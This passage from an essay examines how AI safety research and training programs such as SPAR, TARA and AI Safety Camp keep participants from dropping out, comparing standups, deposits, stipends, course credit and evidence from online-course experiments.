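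A midterm report also comes late. The spring 2025 round lasted just under 14 weeks, so a report at the halfway point would arrive around week seven. By then, a mentee who stopped working in week two would have been gone for five weeks. Teams can notice sooner with standups, which are short, regular reports where each person tells the team what they did, what they will do next and what is blocking them.

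Suppose a mentor and four mentees post standups every Sunday. In week three, one mentee writes, "Cleaned half the dataset. Next: the other half. Blocked: nothing." The following Sunday, the other three post and this mentee doesn't. On Monday the mentor sends a private message: "I didn't see an update from you. Did something come up? It's fine if you got nothing done." By Wednesday the mentee hasn't answered, so the mentor emails to offer a 15-minute call. On Thursday the mentee replies that a deadline at work will take up the next two weeks. The mentor gives the rest of the dataset to someone else and agrees with the mentee on a small task to start after the deadline.

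If the mentee still hadn't replied by the next Sunday, the mentor should reassign the work, tell the organizers, and let the mentee know that a smaller task is available if they come back. The dataset would then have sat untouched for two weeks at most.

Standups are more useful for catching people who come to every weekly call but do no work in between than for noticing absences, which the call would also reveal. If a mentee's plan is "the other half of the dataset" three Sundays in a row, the mentor has a reason to ask about it while there is still time to change the plan.

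Standups can backfire, though. Someone who has done nothing for a week may be too embarrassed to say so, skip the report, and find it even harder to post the next week. Mentors should therefore accept "nothing this week" as a report. No research program appears to have compared teams with and without standups, so the case for them is based on reasoning rather than data.

### Private talks and lighter workloads

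The fullest public account of keeping people in a mostly remote program is *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp*, by the two organizers of the 2025 Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp. Participants spent five weeks working remotely through ARENA, a demanding curriculum of AI safety programming exercises, and then a week in Finland on their own projects. Before the program began, the organizers set a goal of losing no more than 33% of participants, an informal benchmark that people who had run similar programs told them was respectable.

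The organizers tried to find out early who had time. They narrowed about 80 applicants down to 25, who each had a 30-minute interview and took an hour-long coding test. In the interviews, they asked applicants what other commitments they had during the program and whether they would fly to Finland at their own expense. They admitted that this was a fuzzy way to judge commitment. It is still better than asking people how committed they are, since applicants can describe a summer job more accurately than their future enthusiasm. All 13 people who received an offer accepted.

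About half the participants joined a part-time track. Vili, the organizer who taught, had long hesitated to offer it because the material was so strenuous, but later considered it entirely the right choice. Vili met with each part-time participant to pick the parts of the curriculum that would help them most. Without this track, the organizers would have had to turn away talented people or hold them to a workload they couldn't manage.

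Bootcamp participants tried pair programming, in which two people write code together, only a few times, although other programs using the same curriculum had recommended it and the organizers offered to match people up. The organizers blamed time differences of up to 16 hours, participants working at different speeds, and their own failure to arrange social events early on. They added coffee chats about halfway through, but these soon stopped. The bootcamp still kept nearly everyone, so a remote program can apparently retain people without much contact among them, at least if they can work independently. This is weaker evidence about research teams whose members need each other's results.

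The one-to-one talks seem to have gone much better. Vili found several participants very stressed, and they noticeably relaxed after a short conversation. Vili also sometimes cut part of the agreed workload, on the reasonable view that doing less is better than quitting. The organizers also recommended anonymous feedback, because private talks can give a biased picture of how things are going.

Research mentors could easily copy both measures, but reducing the workload causes more problems in a team. When a SPAR mentee drops an experiment, a teammate has to run it or the project has to shrink, whereas nobody has to make up a chapter that a bootcamp participant skips. Cutting workloads also makes attrition harder to interpret, since a program can keep almost everyone if it cuts the work enough.

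The bootcamp's final attrition was 8%, which is one person out of either the 13 who accepted or the 12 the organizers describe as the cohort. This is far below their ceiling, but it would not be very surprising even in a program with a dropout problem. If each of 12 participants independently had a one-in-four chance of quitting, the group would lose no more than one person about 16% of the time. The organizers also checked that participants had bought their flights to Finland. Quitting after that would have wasted money, so the trip may have worked a little like a deposit, although the organizers later found some funds for travel support.

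### Deposits

TARA gave participants an explicit financial stake in finishing. They met in Sydney and Melbourne for 14 full Saturdays between March and May 2025 and worked through parts of the ARENA curriculum in pairs. Each paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, which TARA called a bond, and got back 165 dollars if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. Of the 21 participants, 19 (90%) finished. Yanni Kyriacos, the program's founder, had set a target of at least 80% in the funding proposal *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*.

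The effect of TARA's deposit on its completion rate can't be separated from that of its weekly meetings, because every participant had both. One reason to credit the deposit is that AIS Collab Germany, which took none, had a completion rate of 46% among those it accepted in summer 2024. But TARA's participants also met in person every Saturday, with a partner to work with and organizers who would notice if they were missing. Those who finished put their chances of completing the same curriculum alone at 42% on average, and nine of the 19 said 30% or less. These are guesses, and only from people who stayed, but they suggest that the weekly structure mattered a great deal.

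The deposit was also small compared with the time involved. A participant who quit halfway through would have lost $165 and regained seven Saturdays, which is about $24 per Saturday. Few software engineers would keep attending a program they disliked for that amount. A deposit could also raise the completion rate by leading people with doubts to turn down their place before the program begins, without changing anyone's behavior during it. TARA's organizers did not report whether anyone refused to pay.

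A larger group would show whether the 90% completion rate was luck. Kyriacos counted about 75 accepted participants in six cities for the first round of 2026, which was due to end on 13 June. TARA's organizers gave figures for satisfaction and later careers when they advertised the next round, but no completion rate, and none for 2026 appears to be public. It is also unclear whether these participants paid a deposit, because the organizers had described the 2026 program as free and did not mention one.

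The main objection to deposits is that they deter people with little money. A 150-dollar deposit that an engineer in Sydney would hardly notice may force a student in a poorer country to turn down the place. People with unpredictable lives, such as carers and shift workers, are also more likely to lose the money. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) found a similar problem with savings. The experiment randomly offered low-income people an account in which they chose both a savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it. The offer increased savings substantially on average, but 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the penalties may have been too weak to change their behavior. Savings accounts differ from research programs, but the result shows that people can agree to a penalty in good faith and end up worse off.

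Programs could waive the deposit for anyone who can't afford it, but this would remove the incentive for those participants. Refunding everyone who gives notice and hands over their work would probably be better. A student with a family emergency would then get the deposit back, and teams would be more likely to know in advance that someone is leaving.

No controlled trial of a refundable deposit in a volunteer research program appears to exist, and existing experiments with deposits don't establish whether one would reduce dropout. Lipman et al. (2022) asked 228 students about their willingness to pay a deposit and later gave them a task that measured effort. A quarter of the students didn't complete the second session. The researchers note that rewards and deposits can differ substantially both in how many people accept them and in how well they work. *Study More Tomorrow* (2022) describes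 a randomized trial of a contract that committed college students to attend tutoring if their midterm grade fell below a set threshold. That trial tested who wants such a contract, not whether paying a deposit makes people finish a program.

### Stipends and course credit

AI Safety Camp would rather pay participants than charge them. When raising money for the 2026 edition, its organizers argued that stipends act as a commitment device, an arrangement people enter now that makes it harder to quit later. They also said stipends let young researchers concentrate on the project without taking side jobs. They proposed $1,500 for each lead and $1,000 for each team member, but only for those who said the money would help their work.

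The second argument is more convincing. A team member who works 10 hours a week for 14 weeks would earn about seven dollars an hour, which could replace some paid work for a student, though not for an engineer. Whether the stipend also discourages quitting depends on when the camp pays it. If people receive the full amount in January, they lose no money by leaving in February. A stipend paid at the end gives them a reason to stay, but doesn't help them pay rent during the program. Monthly payments would be a sensible compromise.

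Stipends avoid the main problem with deposits because they favor people with little money, but they are far more expensive. TARA's deposit scheme cost it 15 Australian dollars per finisher, or 285 in total, whereas the camp wanted about 230,000 US dollars to cover stipends for 40 projects. The camp has not published a comparison of dropout with and without stipends. Comparing paid and unpaid members of the same edition wouldn't be enough to show whether stipends reduce dropout, because those who ask for money probably differ from those who don't in how much free time they have.

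Universities can offer academic credit as a cheaper incentive. In SPAR's first round, Berkeley participants could earn research credits through the organizers' faculty advisor, Stuart Russell. A student who quits a project taken for credit may have to earn those credits elsewhere, which could be a stronger reason to stay than 150 dollars. The organizers didn't report how many of the 17 Berkeley mentees used this option, or whether those who did were more likely to finish. Credit is of little use to a program whose mentees are mostly at other universities or have already graduated.

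### When a mentor leaves

None of these incentives helps a team that has lost its mentor. The simplest protection is to have two mentors run a project together, which SPAR allows. If one leaves, the other already knows the research and the mentees, as long as both have been actively involved.

A team coordinator, a role AI Safety Camp used in 2024, also offers some protection if the lead disappears, because the coordinator can keep meetings going and tell the organizers who is working on what. But the camp expected the lead to redirect the research when it went wrong, and a coordinator may not know enough to do that. Five of that year's projects were still cancelled, though some perhaps before they had a team.

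A mentor who gives notice before leaving can do a lot to save the project. Suppose a mentor starts a new job in week six and can no longer supervise. Before leaving, they should write down which results they trust, what they would try next and what they would drop, and give the team access to all code and data. They should then hold one call with the mentees and the new mentor. If nobody suitable can take over, an experienced mentee could lead a smaller version of the project, with an occasional call to an outside researcher. Failing that, the team can spend two weeks writing up what it has, which is much better than a long wait for a replacement.

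Programs could make it easier to replace a mentor by asking every mentor to name a possible successor in the project proposal. SPAR's mentor guidance has no procedure for this, and no program appears to have reported how often such handovers succeed.

### Experiments with online students

Researchers have done much more careful tests of ways to keep people in online courses. Patterson (2018), in *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?*, tested three software tools in a free Stanford University statistics course. According to the 2015 working paper, the course lasted nine weeks, and Patterson randomly divided 657 students into four groups. All the students installed software that tracked their computer use, and the control group got nothing else.

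Students in the commitment group could limit how long they spent on distracting websites each day. The limit was initially a goal they had stated, and they could change it in response to a daily email. Once they exceeded it, the software blocked those sites, and they had to give a reason to unblock each one. The reminder group saw a message after every half hour on distracting sites, and the focus group could block such sites for up to an hour when they opened the course page.

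| Group | Students | Course completion compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 160 | +10.7 percentage points | about +1 to +20 |
| Reminders | 166 | +1.1 | about −9 to +11 |
| Focus tool | 161 | +1.4 | about −8 to +11 |

The daily limit raised the completion rate from roughly 27% of students, a relative increase of 40%. Students with the limit also spent 5.5 more hours on the course and got better grades. This is good evidence that the limit helped, but the true effect could be anywhere from tiny to very large. The participants were also unusual. Only 18% of eligible students agreed to install tracking software, for up to $12 in gift cards, and 85% of those who did had finished college.

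The tool's success is little evidence about deposits or stipends, because the tool made it harder to waste time but didn't make people lose money if they quit. It would help a mentee who loses their evenings to social media, but not one who is busy with exams or a job. A 40% improvement is also impossible for a program that already keeps most of its people, such as the ninth AI Safety Camp, which kept about 89% of its team members. The weak result for reminders is also little evidence against standups. Patterson's reminders were automatic pop-ups, which each student in that group saw 48 times on average, and a pop-up is much easier to ignore than a mentor asking if you are all right.

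Planning prompts, which ask students when and how they will fit coursework into their lives, are closer to what research programs do. Researchers who had found impressive improvements in smaller studies expected an easy success when they ran a study with nearly 250,000 online students (Young, 2020, *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*). *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) reports that the prompts raised engagement in the first few weeks but not completion. Across the methods tested, moving to a wide range of courses could cut the average benefit by a factor of about ten. Kizilcec and colleagues concluded that supporting diverse students online takes more than a light-touch intervention.

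Andor, Fels and colleagues (2018) also found no overall effect of planning prompts on completion, and ruled out an average improvement of more than 3%. In one course, however, the prompt raised completion by 19%, and an organizer who had tested it only there could have wrongly concluded that it works in general. TARA and the Finnish bootcamp each reported on a single small group, so their low attrition could mislead other organizers in the same way.

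Prompts may work better in a research team, where a mentor reads the plan and asks about it the next week. Or they may add nothing, because mentors who hold weekly meetings already ask what people will do next. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities because they studied online students, who mostly work alone and have nobody waiting for their results.

In a randomized experiment in higher education, Brade, Himmler and colleagues (2024) found that reminding students to follow their program's recommended structure had limited effects. They also tested a commitment device and report stronger effects for students they suspected of procrastinating. *Combining deadlines and reminders* is a registered trial in agricultural education to test whether the two work better together.
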